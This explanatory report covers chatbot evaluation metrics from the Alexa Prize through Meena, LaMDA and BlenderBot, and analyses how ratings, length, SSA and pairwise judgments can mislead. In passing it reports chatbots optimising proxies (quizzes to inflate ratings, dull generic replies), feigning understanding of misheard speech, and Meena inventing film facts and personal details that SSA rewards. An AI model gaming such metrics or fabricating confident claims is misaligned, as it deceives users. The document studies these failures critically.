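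Amazon could therefore tell which chatbot people preferred, but not reliably which conversations had gone well. A team that wanted to train on ratings also needed to know which individual replies had earned them. Fang reports that the team behind Alana, a finalist in 2017 and 2018, tried to train its reply ranker on ratings but found them too unstable.

### Sounding Board and the effect of length

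Sounding Board, from the University of Washington, won the first competition in 2017. It relied mostly on hand-written rules to take users through fun facts, jokes, headlines and talk about movies, acknowledge their reactions, and offer a new topic when they seemed to lose interest. It also replied as if it had understood users when it hadn't. In a sample conversation about Superman, the speech recognizer garbles what was probably the name Lois Lane, and the chatbot answers "Interesting" and moves on to the film's directors.

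Fang, who led the student team, later analyzed 68,453 rated conversations with Sounding Board. The number of turns correlated with the rating at only 0.15. Fang then labeled turns by what the user or chatbot was doing, and compared the number of each kind with its share of the conversation:

| Kind of turn | Correlation of the number with the rating | Correlation of the share with the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
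| User goes along without a negative reaction | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| User accepts a proposed topic | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| User rejects a proposed topic | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| User shows no interest in the content | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Chatbot negotiates what to talk about | 0.09 | −0.10 |

Conversations with more rejected topics get slightly higher ratings, because longer conversations contain more of everything and people tend to rate them a little higher. Measuring rejections as a share of the conversation removes most of this effect and gives the more sensible result that users who keep rejecting topics are less happy. Fang warns that judging a chatbot by its number of turns could encourage redundant replies, which was also a weakness of XiaoIce's measure.

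The most ambitious research also did not earn the best ratings. Ram and colleagues concluded that improving the user experience took the least effort and brought the largest gains, and that teams that focused on science at the expense of user experience did not become top performers. When the Alana team tested its system by removing one part at a time, removing the ELIZA-based rules affected ratings most.

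### MILABOT: learning from users' scores

The University of Montreal's MILABOT was the most thorough attempt to train on the ratings. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes 22 programs, including ELIZA-style templates, a question-answering service, and neural networks that retrieved or wrote text, each of which proposed a reply. Some proposals were awful, such as "bye doggie" for a user who mentioned having two rabbits, so the team put its effort into the rule for choosing among them.

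The team first had crowd workers rate how appropriate replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, which produced nearly 200,000 labels. The workers tended to overrate generic replies, which are fine once but tiresome when repeated, so the team lowered many of those labels by hand. The team then trained a neural network to predict the labels, and every later version started from this network.

To take users' opinions into account, the team then used 4,340 rated conversations to build a reward model that predicted the user's final score from a reply and the conversation so far. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real scores. Its mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the average score.

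Another version skipped the reward model and learned from the scores directly, with a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. For each recorded reply, it changed the network's weights in proportion to

c × r × (the direction that makes this reply more likely)

Here r is the user's score divided by the number of turns, or zero if the user's next message was negative. The factor c is the new system's probability of choosing the reply divided by the old system's, which corrects for learning from the old system's conversations. A four-star conversation of 20 turns gives each reply 0.2. Oddly, a one-star conversation of two turns can give each reply 0.5. Unless the user reacted badly to a reply, it gets the same credit as the others in its conversation, however good or dull it was.

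The last version was trained in a simulation. The simulator drew a real user message from the logs, the system chose a reply, and the network trained on crowd labels scored it from −2 to +2. Another model predicted what kind of message the user would send next, such as a question or a complaint, and the simulator drew another message of that kind. The system could learn to choose replies that improved the later conversation, but its rewards were based on the judgments of crowd workers rather than Alexa users.

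In the summer of 2017 the team compared these versions in an A/B test, with about 200 users for each. The margin of error on each rating is about 0.2, and length counts messages from both sides:

| How the version chose replies | Average rating | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple hand-written rule | 2.86 | 31.8 |
| Crowd labels | 2.80 | 34.9 |
| Reward model | 2.74 | 27.8 |
| REINFORCE on users' scores | 2.86 | 37.5 |
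| REINFORCE with the reward model | 2.84 | 34.6 |
| Simulation | 3.15 | 30.3 |

The simulation version won clearly, and none of the three that learned from users' scores beat the hand-written rule. REINFORCE had the longest conversations, which Serban and colleagues took as a sign of engagement, though they suspected that some of the extra length came from frustrated users repeating themselves in the hope of a better answer. REINFORCE had learned a cautious strategy that strongly favored generic template replies, while the simulation version took more risks with facts and quotations from the news.

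The team then ran two more tests with only the simulation and REINFORCE versions. REINFORCE scored higher in the first, 3.06 to 2.92, and the simulation version scored higher in the second, 3.06 to 3.03. Serban and colleagues suggest that children, who had been on holiday during the first test, were more forgiving of risky replies, but chance is a simpler explanation because neither difference was statistically significant.

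The MILABOT team concludes that the REINFORCE version and the simulation version both improved substantially on all the others. This isn't justified for REINFORCE, which only tied with the hand-written rule when the two ran side by side. Its higher scores came in later weeks, when the rule was no longer in the test, and the team warns against comparing scores from different weeks. The evidence for the simulation version is stronger but comes from only one test. MILABOT did not reach the finals, although its best version scored above the semifinal average of 2.92.

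### Athena: choosing topics by stars and length

Athena, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, was a finalist in 2021. Its designers applied the competition's two criteria to the choice of topic. For each topic, Juraska and colleagues added up over all rated conversations:

topic score = sum of (utterances on the topic × the conversation's rating)

They then compared each topic with Athena's average and used the results to decide what to bring up. Movies, animals, video games, music and hobbies did best.

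This score gives length a lot of weight. Forty utterances about dinosaurs in a two-star conversation add 80 points, more than the 75 added by fifteen utterances about comic books in a five-star conversation. Even a one-star conversation adds points, so low ratings never reduce a topic's score. A topic that Athena raises often will collect more utterances, which could keep it at the top. When the team looked only at how often a topic appeared in conversations with four or five stars, comic books and Harry Potter were among the best, but neither made the top group once length counted.

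The team also ran a 22-day A/B test of topics chosen to suit the user, such as sports for someone who plays baseball. Conversations with personal topics had an average rating of 4.02 and an average length of 38.1, compared with 3.85 and 35.1 without them. Both differences were statistically significant. But the analysis covered only conversations of at least six turns in which Athena had proposed a topic, so the 4.02 is not comparable with the competition's target of 4. Dropping conversations after the random assignment also weakens the comparison between the two groups, since personal topics may have affected which users stayed for six turns.

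Topic scores were only one of Athena's objectives. A separate ranker, trained on about 10,000 hand-labeled utterances, chose among the draft replies. Many drafts came from hand-written conversation plans, which the team still found the most reliable source. The team also tried neural networks that wrote their own replies, but could not guarantee that the replies made sense, so it used the networks only for short experiments.

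### Games and offensive replies

Some teams added games and quizzes as an easier way to get higher ratings and longer conversations. Khatri and colleagues describe two sudden jumps in the number of turns that this caused in 2017. Amazon told the teams to remove the games and quizzes both times, and banned them in 2018. If users enjoyed a quiz and wanted to come back, the chatbot had done well by the question Amazon asked. But Amazon wanted conversation, and it couldn't tell a conversation from a quiz by the star rating or the length. The games also affected other teams, because users began to expect them. MILABOT's designers added a storyteller after many people asked for stories, possibly because rival chatbots had offered them.

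Offensive replies were a problem mainly because teams drew on Reddit, Twitter and movie subtitles. When a user said their favorite movie was Star Wars, one of MILABOT's programs proposed the reply "Now whisper it to me, one more time bby", taken from Reddit. The selection rule had to keep such lines from reaching users, many of whom seemed to be children.

Amazon monitored the conversations and took a chatbot offline for at least six hours if it said something profane or offensive. Ram and colleagues say this remained rare but give no count. Their best early filter for insults caught only 40% of them, so some offensive replies may have gone unnoticed. A better classifier in 2018 reached 96% accuracy on Amazon's test, compared with 81% for a list of banned words. It could flag "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told", which contains no banned word but could upset a child. User ratings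 were little help in finding offensive replies, because an offended user could leave without giving a rating.

### How close anyone came to twenty minutes

At the end of the 2017 semifinals, the median conversation lasted 1 minute 35 seconds, and nine out of ten ended within 5 minutes 43 seconds. Late in the 2018 semifinals, the median was 2 minutes 8 seconds, about a tenth of the 20-minute goal. In 2021 the median was still a little over two minutes, and the average rating across all the chatbots was 3.41.

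These medians include the accidental conversations, and many people may have wanted to talk to a smart speaker for only a couple of minutes. The finals were a fairer test of whether a chatbot could last 20 minutes, because Amazon told the people talking to the chatbots to continue until the judges wanted to stop. Neither the 2017 winner nor the 2018 winner reached the target length or rating. Sounding Board won in 2017 with an average of 10 minutes 22 seconds and a rating of 3.17, and Gunrock won in 2018 with 9 minutes 59 seconds and 3.1.

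Gunrock also scored slightly lower than Sounding Board, although the public had rated every 2018 finalist above the previous winner. Different judges, or judges who expected more by then, could easily explain a gap that small. In 2021, in the competition's fourth round, Amazon was still offering the grand prize for conversation that lasted 20 minutes and earned a rating of 4.

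## Meena: predicting the next reply, judged for sense and specificity

The Alexa Prize teams relied heavily on hand-written rules, partly because they couldn't count on neural networks to write replies that made sense. Since about 2015, other researchers had been trying to do without rules by training a single network on a large collection of conversations so that it learned how people reply. Google's Meena, announced in January 2020, was the largest such network at the time. Google trained it only to predict the next word of a reply, and judged the result with a new test, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA).

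### Learning to reply from movie subtitles

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015), both at Google, used a sequence-to-sequence network, which takes one string of words and produces another. Researchers had already used such networks to translate sentences, but Vinyals and Le trained theirs on messages and their replies. They trained it like any other language model, except that it predicted each word of the reply from the message as well as from the reply so far.

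Vinyals and Le trained one version on 62 million sentences of movie subtitles. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so they treated every line as a reply to the line before it, even though the same character was often still talking. The network reached a perplexity of 17 on lines it had not seen, compared with 28 for a simpler model that looks only at the previous four words.

The results were surprisingly good for such crude data. The network answered that the purpose of life is "to serve the greater good" and that cats can't fly, but it also answered that spiders have three legs. Its answers were sometimes inconsistent. It gave its occupation as lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and as doctor when asked "what do you do?" Four judges compared its answers to 200 questions with those of Cleverbot, a popular older chatbot. At least three judges preferred the network's answer on 97 questions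 and Cleverbot's on 60.

Vinyals and Le wrote that they were "optimizing the wrong objective function". People usually talk to exchange information, and often to pursue some longer-term purpose, but a network can predict the next line without doing either.

### Why the likeliest reply is "I don't know"

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found a more specific fault in networks of this kind, the overuse of stock replies. Their network ranked "I don't know" as the top reply to "How old are you?", far ahead of "Twenty-five", and also as the top reply to "What is your name?" Only 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data contained "I don't know", yet four stock lines, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the network's replies.

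For example, suppose 100 movie characters are asked "How old are you?" Four answer "I don't know", and the other 96 give their ages, but the numbers and wordings vary so much that no single answer occurs more than three times. "I don't know" is then the most common reply. It also fits almost any other question, so the network can predict it without using what the message says.

A network that learned these frequencies perfectly would have learned nothing false. If it picked replies at random according to their probabilities, it would say "I don't know" 4% of the time, as the characters do. But if it always sent the single most probable reply, it would say "I don't know" every time. Li and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective, but the selection rule is at least as much to blame.

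### The mutual-information remedy

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply T to a message S that has the highest value of

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T | S) is the probability of the reply given the message, and p(T) is its probability regardless of the message. The number λ sets the penalty for replies that are common whatever the message. The formula gives ordinary likelihood when λ is 0 and the mutual information between the message and the reply when λ is 1, which measures how much more probable the message makes the reply.

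Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after "How old are you?" and 0.005 in general, while "Twenty-five" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.00002 in general. "I don't know" is five times as likely after the question. But suppose the system scores each reply by taking the natural log of its probability after the question and subtracting λ times the natural log of its general probability. With λ at 0.5, "I don't know" scores about −1.26 and "Twenty-five" about −0.11, so the system answers "Twenty-five."

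Bayes' theorem turns the formula into another that ranks the replies in the same order:

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

The new term, p(S | T), is the probability of the message given the reply. Someone who sees only the answer "Twenty-five" can make a good guess at the question, but "I don't know" could follow nearly anything.

Although the paper's title calls the formula an objective, Li and colleagues trained their networks on likelihood as usual and applied the formula only when choosing replies, so that they could adjust λ without retraining.

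Both formulas caused practical problems. Subtracting log p(T) penalizes ordinary fluent English along with dull replies, and the system started to choose ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine how the reply continues. With the other formula, the system has to finish a reply before it can calculate p(S | T), so they had the network draft a long list of replies and reranked them with a second network trained to predict messages from replies. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out that training this reverse network takes extra time. Reranking also can't help if every draft is dull, a limit it shares with best-of-N sampling.

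The replies became more varied. For "How come you never say it?", the system replaced "I don't know" with "Because I don't want to hurt you". Other replies were livelier but no better as answers, such as "I've been looking all over for you" in response to "You haven't been given an assignment in this case".

On 1,000 Twitter messages, judges preferred the reranked replies to the network's usual ones by a small but statistically significant margin. However, Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer specific replies to generic ones. The test therefore shows that the method made replies more specific, as intended, but not that people enjoyed them more.

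### Word overlap and human judgement

Li and colleagues chose λ to maximize BLEU, a score that counts the short word sequences a reply shares with a person's reply. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) checked whether BLEU and similar scores agreed with people's opinions.

In one example, someone suggests going to see a movie. The real reply was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot that answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" gets a BLEU score of zero because the two replies share no words, even though both are reasonable.

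For the main test, volunteers from a computer science department rated 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the ratings. BLEU-2 counts matching sequences of up to two words, and BLEU-4 up to four. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and ROUGE counts matching words that appear in the same order.

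| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the judges against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with the judges' ratings. The judges agreed closely, so noisy ratings can't explain the poor results. The replies ranged from lines drawn at random to lines a person had written for the purpose. That range made it easy for the judges to agree, and it should have made their ratings easy to match with automatic scores too.

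Liu and colleagues also tried scores that compare the meanings of words instead of the words themselves, and these did no better. In one Twitter conversation, a user wrote that they had never felt sadder, and a friend asked why. These scores rated "i'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" highly as the next line.

The sample was small, and each chatbot reply was compared with only one human reply. More reference replies might have helped, but researchers seldom have them. Liu and colleagues left out perplexity because it doesn't score individual replies and can't be calculated for some chatbots. It remained unclear whether perplexity tracked human judgement any better.

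### How Google trained Meena

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked whether making a network much larger would be enough for good conversation. Their chatbot, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters (the internal weights that training adjusts) and based each reply on up to seven earlier turns. They trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations for 30 days, using 2,048 processor cores, and it reached a perplexity of 10.2. This isn't comparable with Vinyals and Le's 17, because Meena predicted pieces of words from a list of about 8,000, while the earlier network predicted whole words from a list of 100,000.

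Meena was trained only to minimize perplexity, but the choice of data mattered too. The team removed messages that a classifier flagged as possibly offensive, and any message that occurred more than 100 times. The second filter probably removed many stock replies, including "I don't know" as a complete message, which would have made the training data less dull than ordinary conversation.

### The two questions behind SSA

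Adiwardana and colleagues wanted a human test that was simple enough for crowd workers to answer consistently. The workers judged each reply by two questions:

- Does it make sense? They answered no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.
- Is it specific to the conversation? They considered this only if the reply made sense, and otherwise the answer was automatically no.

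If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" also makes sense, and it is specific to what the person said. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific.

To show why they needed the second question, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of conversation openings, judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, so a test for sense alone would have ranked GenericBot higher. None of GenericBot's replies was specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

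The fixed test contained 1,477 openings of one to three turns, some from Loebner Prize transcripts. In the interactive version, people talked to each chatbot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 messages, counting both sides. They knew they were talking to a machine, so the test did not reward chatbots for passing as human.

On the fixed test, crowd workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66% of the time on whether it was specific, and the team used the majority vote of five workers. In a separate check, workers judged whether replies looked like something a human might say. Chatbots with a higher SSA also scored higher on this measure, with an R squared of 0.96.

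### The scores

In the interactive test, Meena had an SSA of 72% as it came out of training, and 79% after the team had tuned how it chose replies and added filters. People talking to one another scored 86%. The other chatbots were well behind:

| | Makes sense | Specific | SSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
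| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

Human replies failed the specificity test a quarter of the time, because people also sometimes say "OK" or run out of ideas. A chatbot could score higher than humans by never giving a generic reply, but it would probably be tiring to talk to.

Some of the rivals were at a disadvantage. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize five times, but Google tested the free web version, not the one that competed. DialoGPT's designers reranked its replies with the method of Li and colleagues but had not released the reverse network this requires, so Google tested DialoGPT without that step and wrote its own program to generate the replies. The reranking was meant to reduce dull replies, so its absence may partly explain DialoGPT's low specificity. Even so, Meena's lead of 79% to 56% is large and unlikely to come only from these problems.

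### Does lower perplexity mean better conversation?

The team also compared eight versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training. Versions with lower perplexity had higher SSA, and a straight line relating the two measures accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). In the blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) called this surprising, since researchers had long looked for an automatic score that agreed with human judges. The Meena paper suggests that lower perplexity alone might bring a chatbot to the human SSA of 86%.

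This is good evidence that perplexity was useful for developing Meena, but much weaker evidence that it measures conversational quality in general. The eight versions were trained on the same data and generated replies by the same method, so they differed mainly in how well they predicted text. A comparison of networks trained on different data could easily give another result, because a network can predict dull conversations very well. Adiwardana and colleagues say it is unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

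Meena's improvement from 72% to 79% also shows that perplexity doesn't fully determine SSA. The network and its perplexity stayed the same, and the whole gain came from changes to how the system selected replies. SSA was not part of the training loss, but the team used it to help decide which of these changes to keep.

### Sample-and-rank

Meena chose its replies by a version of best-of-N sampling that the team called sample-and-rank. The network drafted 20 replies, picking each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, and then returned the draft to which it had assigned the highest probability.

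A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the random choices are. The network gives each possible next word i a raw score zᵢ, and the temperature T changes the probabilities as follows:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Higher temperatures produce more names and other unusual words, but also more mistakes. The team first used 0.88.

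The usual alternative was beam search, which keeps a list of the most probable partial replies and extends them word by word. Its replies are more probable than those from random sampling, but worse. For "Why do you like the ocean?", its top results included "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." and several near copies. Random sampling produced "It's pretty and soothing" and a story about moving to Hawaii to study marine biology.

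Li and colleagues had rejected random sampling in a footnote, arguing that researchers should find a proper objective instead of adding noise to an inadequate one. Meena's results favor sampling, at least for a network that predicts this well. Sampling keeps the variety of the training conversations, and ranking the sampled replies removes many of the failures.

On the fixed test, choosing the most probable of 20 drafts raised SSA by about 10 points over sending a single draft. With 400 drafts, fewer replies made sense than with 20, and specificity hardly improved. The most probable of 400 drafts is closer to what beam search would find, so this looks like a small case of Goodhart's law, in which selecting too strongly for probability made the replies worse.

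Two changes raised Meena's score from 72% to 79%. Restricting each random choice to the 40 most probable words, with the temperature at 1, added two points. A rule that discards any draft reply too similar to an earlier turn added the other five. About a third of conversations with the original Meena had become repetitive towards the end. In one, Meena told a joke about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, then gave the same punchline for a chicken and a mouse. The final version also had a filter for offensive replies.

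### XiaoIce: 31% on SSA, 23 turns per session

XiaoIce came last, below even GenericBot's 35%, although GenericBot earned its score on the fixed test and not in live conversation. On turns per session (CPS), Microsoft had put it well ahead of people:

| | CPS, from Microsoft | SSA, from Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XiaoIce | 23 | 31% |
| People talking to people | 9 | 86% |

XiaoIce and people rank in opposite order on the two measures. If both measures are roughly right, a chatbot can hold long conversations even when more than half of its replies make no sense.

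But Google's test was unfair to XiaoIce in several ways. In the test, 29 volunteers held 119 conversations with it, and most of them shared one account on the social network Weibo. XiaoIce builds a profile of each user and tracks the conversation, so it may have treated several strangers as one person. The volunteers had no way to reset it between conversations, and they may not always have waited the hour that XiaoIce's team recommended. The team also told Google that Weibo had recently been running a limited version of XiaoIce with the smallest database of replies, and that they expected this version to do worse. A second group of Mandarin speakers gave 25 of the conversations a slightly higher SSA of 36%, so the crowd workers' judgement is unlikely to be the main problem.

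CPS was calculated from conversations with users who had chosen to talk to XiaoIce and could stop whenever they liked, while Google's volunteers were testing it for a set number of turns. The SSA test therefore couldn't measure whether anyone wanted to continue.

Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that Meena had an advantage, because Microsoft had built XiaoIce for long-term engagement, which SSA doesn't measure. Their volunteers found empathy and personality in XiaoIce's replies, and found even the generic ones fun. A lonely user may care more about these qualities than about whether each reply follows from the last. XiaoIce's 31% is still not a good score, but this helps explain how users could enjoy a chatbot that so often failed to make sense.

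### What SSA left out

Adiwardana and colleagues list humor, empathy, deep reasoning and knowledge among the qualities that a later test might add. The conversations in their test were too short to measure long-term memory. Greetings and goodbyes made up a good part of them, which may have helped Cleverbot and Mitsuku, since both handle these reliably. Judges also did not say whether they would want to talk to Meena again. Facebook's BlenderBot, released a few months later, beat Meena on a similar question.

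Judges were supposed to mark false statements as not making sense, but they relied on common sense and might not notice an error. In a randomly chosen sample conversation, Meena recommended *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*, then named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck as the main characters. Neither actor is in either film. A judge who didn't know that would rate the reply both sensible and specific, so it would score higher than an honest "I'm not sure".

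The same applies to what Meena said about itself. In other samples it gave its name as Kimberly and its home as Wisconsin. Even in the example of a good answer about tennis, a program claims to be a fan of Roger Federer. Such claims follow from training a chatbot on human conversations and judging its replies by human likeness, but this approach rewards it for inventing personal details.

SSA also did not measure harm, so an insult could score well if it made sense and was specific to its target. Adiwardana and Luong cited safety and bias as their reasons for not releasing a public demo, though they said Google might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months.

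Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a news article from March 2023, reports that Meena's team wanted at least a limited release. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on the chatbot, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Some employees had Microsoft's Tay in mind. Current and former employees also said that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising business. SSA measures only whether replies are sensible and specific, so a high score could not resolve these concerns.

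### LaMDA: separate scores for separate aims

Google's next version, LaMDA, had up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain that SSA had become too easy. To the question "How do I throw a ball?", a chatbot could reply that you first pick it up and then throw it. The reply makes sense and is specific, but it's useless. They added three measures:

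- **Interestingness** is the share of replies that judges think would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or find unexpected, witty or insightful. Only replies that are already sensible and specific can count.
- **Safety** is the share of replies that break none of a list of rules. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a blog post, gives violent or gory content, slurs, hateful stereotypes and profanity as examples of what the rules forbid.
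- **Groundedness** is the share of replies with factual claims about the world whose claims an authoritative source supports. Replies without such claims don't count, and neither do claims about an invented persona, such as having baked three cakes last week.

Thoppilan and colleagues say they wanted interesting replies rather than replies that keep the user talking. A witty remark can score well even if it ends the conversation. LaMDA's aim therefore differs from XiaoIce's, although judges guessing what would arouse curiosity may well favor replies that prompt another question.

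LaMDA also used its scores differently. For Meena, the human judgements were a test. Google trained LaMDA itself to predict the judges' labels for sense, specificity, interestingness and safety, and used the predictions to select replies. The system drafts several replies, discards those with a predicted safety below a threshold, and sends the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

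Under this rule, a witty reply with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 3.6 and ranks below a plainer one with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which scores 3.8. Google also used the predictions to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the original training data, then trained LaMDA further on them.

To improve groundedness, LaMDA learned to check its drafts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Miró was active until the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the 1970s. LaMDA searched for both names, found no support for the claim, and replied instead that she had practiced Japanese flower arrangement.

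### What the new targets achieved

Increasing the size of the network without the extra training made replies more sensible, specific and interesting, and somewhat better grounded, but hardly improved safety. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, because a network trained only to predict text learns from safe and unsafe text alike. Meena's team had hoped that lower perplexity would lead to human-level SSA. That still looked plausible, but lowering perplexity was the wrong objective for safety.

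The extra training improved every measure. LaMDA's replies made sense 92.3% of the time, and 73.2% of its replies with factual claims had support from a known source. It still scored far below people on safety, and on groundedness when the people could use search tools. It beat crowd workers on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the workers' pay gave them little reason to be interesting.

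Some of the improvement was almost guaranteed, because Google selected LaMDA's replies to please crowd workers and then asked crowd workers to judge them. In a more independent test, Google had LaMDA play Mount Everest and teach people about the mountain. Judges counted a reply as helpful only if its information was correct and useful. They found 65% of LaMDA's replies helpful, compared with 18% for the same network without the extra training. When the two recommended music, the figures were 57% and 31%. The conversations totaled only about 600 turns, but the differences are large.

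Even with source checking, LaMDA made many errors. When it played the role of Mount Everest, about 30% of its replies contained facts that judges couldn't trace to a known source. It also sometimes promised to answer a question later or tried to end the conversation too early. The safety score covered single replies, and Thoppilan and colleagues note that it missed harms that develop slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot.

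Google still didn't release a public demo of LaMDA. This frustrated Daniel De Freitas, who had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, who had later joined him. Fox Business reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose software lets users create and talk to chatbots that play characters such as Socrates.

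## BlenderBot: who would you rather talk to?

Facebook researchers released BlenderBot in April 2020. Their main question in developing it was whether people would want to keep talking with it, a quality they called engagingness. Google's test of Meena had not measured this.

### Enjoyable without seeming human

The work began with a chatbot that people didn't much enjoy, described in *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019). It was a sequence-to-sequence network trained on Twitter messages and then on PersonaChat, a collection of about 9,000 conversations in which crowd workers got to know each other while playing invented people with traits such as being left-handed. Nearly half of the two-word sequences in the chatbot's replies repeated something it had already said, compared with about 5% for people. It also often ignored the last message and asked a generic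 question such as "Do you have any pets?"

The team tried to control four habits: repetition, the use of rare and specific words, how closely a reply related to the last message, and how often the chatbot asked questions. For the first three, they left the network alone and changed how the system built its replies. As it added each word, it ranked the possibilities by

new score = score so far + log P(word) + w × f(word)

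Here P(word) is the network's probability for the word, f(word) measures a feature such as how rare the word is, and w is a weight that the team sets. When someone said they were studying law, the chatbot normally answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A weight of 3 for rare words added the question "How long have you been studying?" With a weight of 7, the chatbot said it had majored in a "spiritual full time philosophy test", and with a weight of 10 it wrote gibberish.

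The team instead used training to control how often the chatbot asked questions. They sorted the training examples into groups, each with a different share of questions, and gave the network the group's number along with each example. They could then request a share, such as 70%, by supplying that group's number.

The team tested 28 versions, each with more than 100 crowd workers. A worker chatted for six turns, then rated the conversation on eight qualities, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For engagingness, workers said how much they had enjoyed talking to the other side. For humanness, they said whether they thought it was a bot or a person. These scores include a correction for harsh and generous raters:

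| | Engagingness | Humanness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original chatbot | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Less repetition | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Less repetition, rarer words | 2.96 | 2.44 |
| Less repetition, more questions | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| People | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Most of the improvement came from repeating less. The best version was almost as enjoyable as a person but scored a full point lower on humanness, so people can evidently enjoy a chatbot even if it seems less human.

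The most engaging version asked a question in about 66% of its replies, more than twice as often as people did. The exact figure doesn't mean much, because a version that asked almost no questions scored 2.84 for engagingness, and each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1. When nearly every reply contained a question, the score fell to 2.74, yet only 12% of workers said this version asked too many. See and colleagues warn that people may be less patient with constant questions in real life, because PersonaChat participants were instructed to get to know each other.

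Making replies relate more closely to the last message didn't help. The researchers had read 100 examples and thought the chatbot ignored the user less often with one such setting, but crowd workers rated it a slightly worse listener. Its replies used rarer words and made less sense, which may have bothered the workers more than it bothered the researchers.

### Comparing whole conversations

Some differences between chatbots barely showed up on the rating scale. Workers gave the version that used rarer words 2.94 for interestingness and the version that didn't 2.84, a gap that could easily be chance. But when other workers read one conversation from each version side by side, 75.5% found the one with rarer words more interesting.

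Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method:

1. Researchers collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots.
2. A judge reads one conversation from each chatbot, side by side, with the people's messages in gray.
3. The judge answers a single question by picking one of the chatbots, and briefly explains why.
4. Other judges do the same with other pairs, and the researchers count the choices.

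Because judges choose between two chatbots instead of scoring each one, it no longer matters that some judges score more generously than others. Judges also read whole conversations, so they notice repetition that they would miss in single replies. Researchers can reuse old conversations, which lets them compare their chatbot with one that its owner has never released.

The wording of the question matters. Li, Weston and Roller tried 13 wordings on pairs where the answer should have been obvious, a person against a weak and very repetitive chatbot. They measured how many judges gave the most common answer:

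| Question | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
| Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
| Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% |
| Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% |
| Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |

Asking who was "more interesting" and who was "more boring" should produce opposite answers, but judges agreed much less about who was boring. The team kept the question about a long conversation to measure engagingness and "sounds more human" to measure humanness. Each percentage comes from about 20 answers about one hand-picked pair of conversations, so a single judge could account for the gap between the two highest.

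Li, Weston and Roller acknowledge that high agreement among judges also doesn't show that a question measures the right thing. The judge reads a short conversation that someone else had and guesses whether a long one would be enjoyable. XiaoIce's turns per session (CPS) had many faults, but it recorded how long people kept talking.

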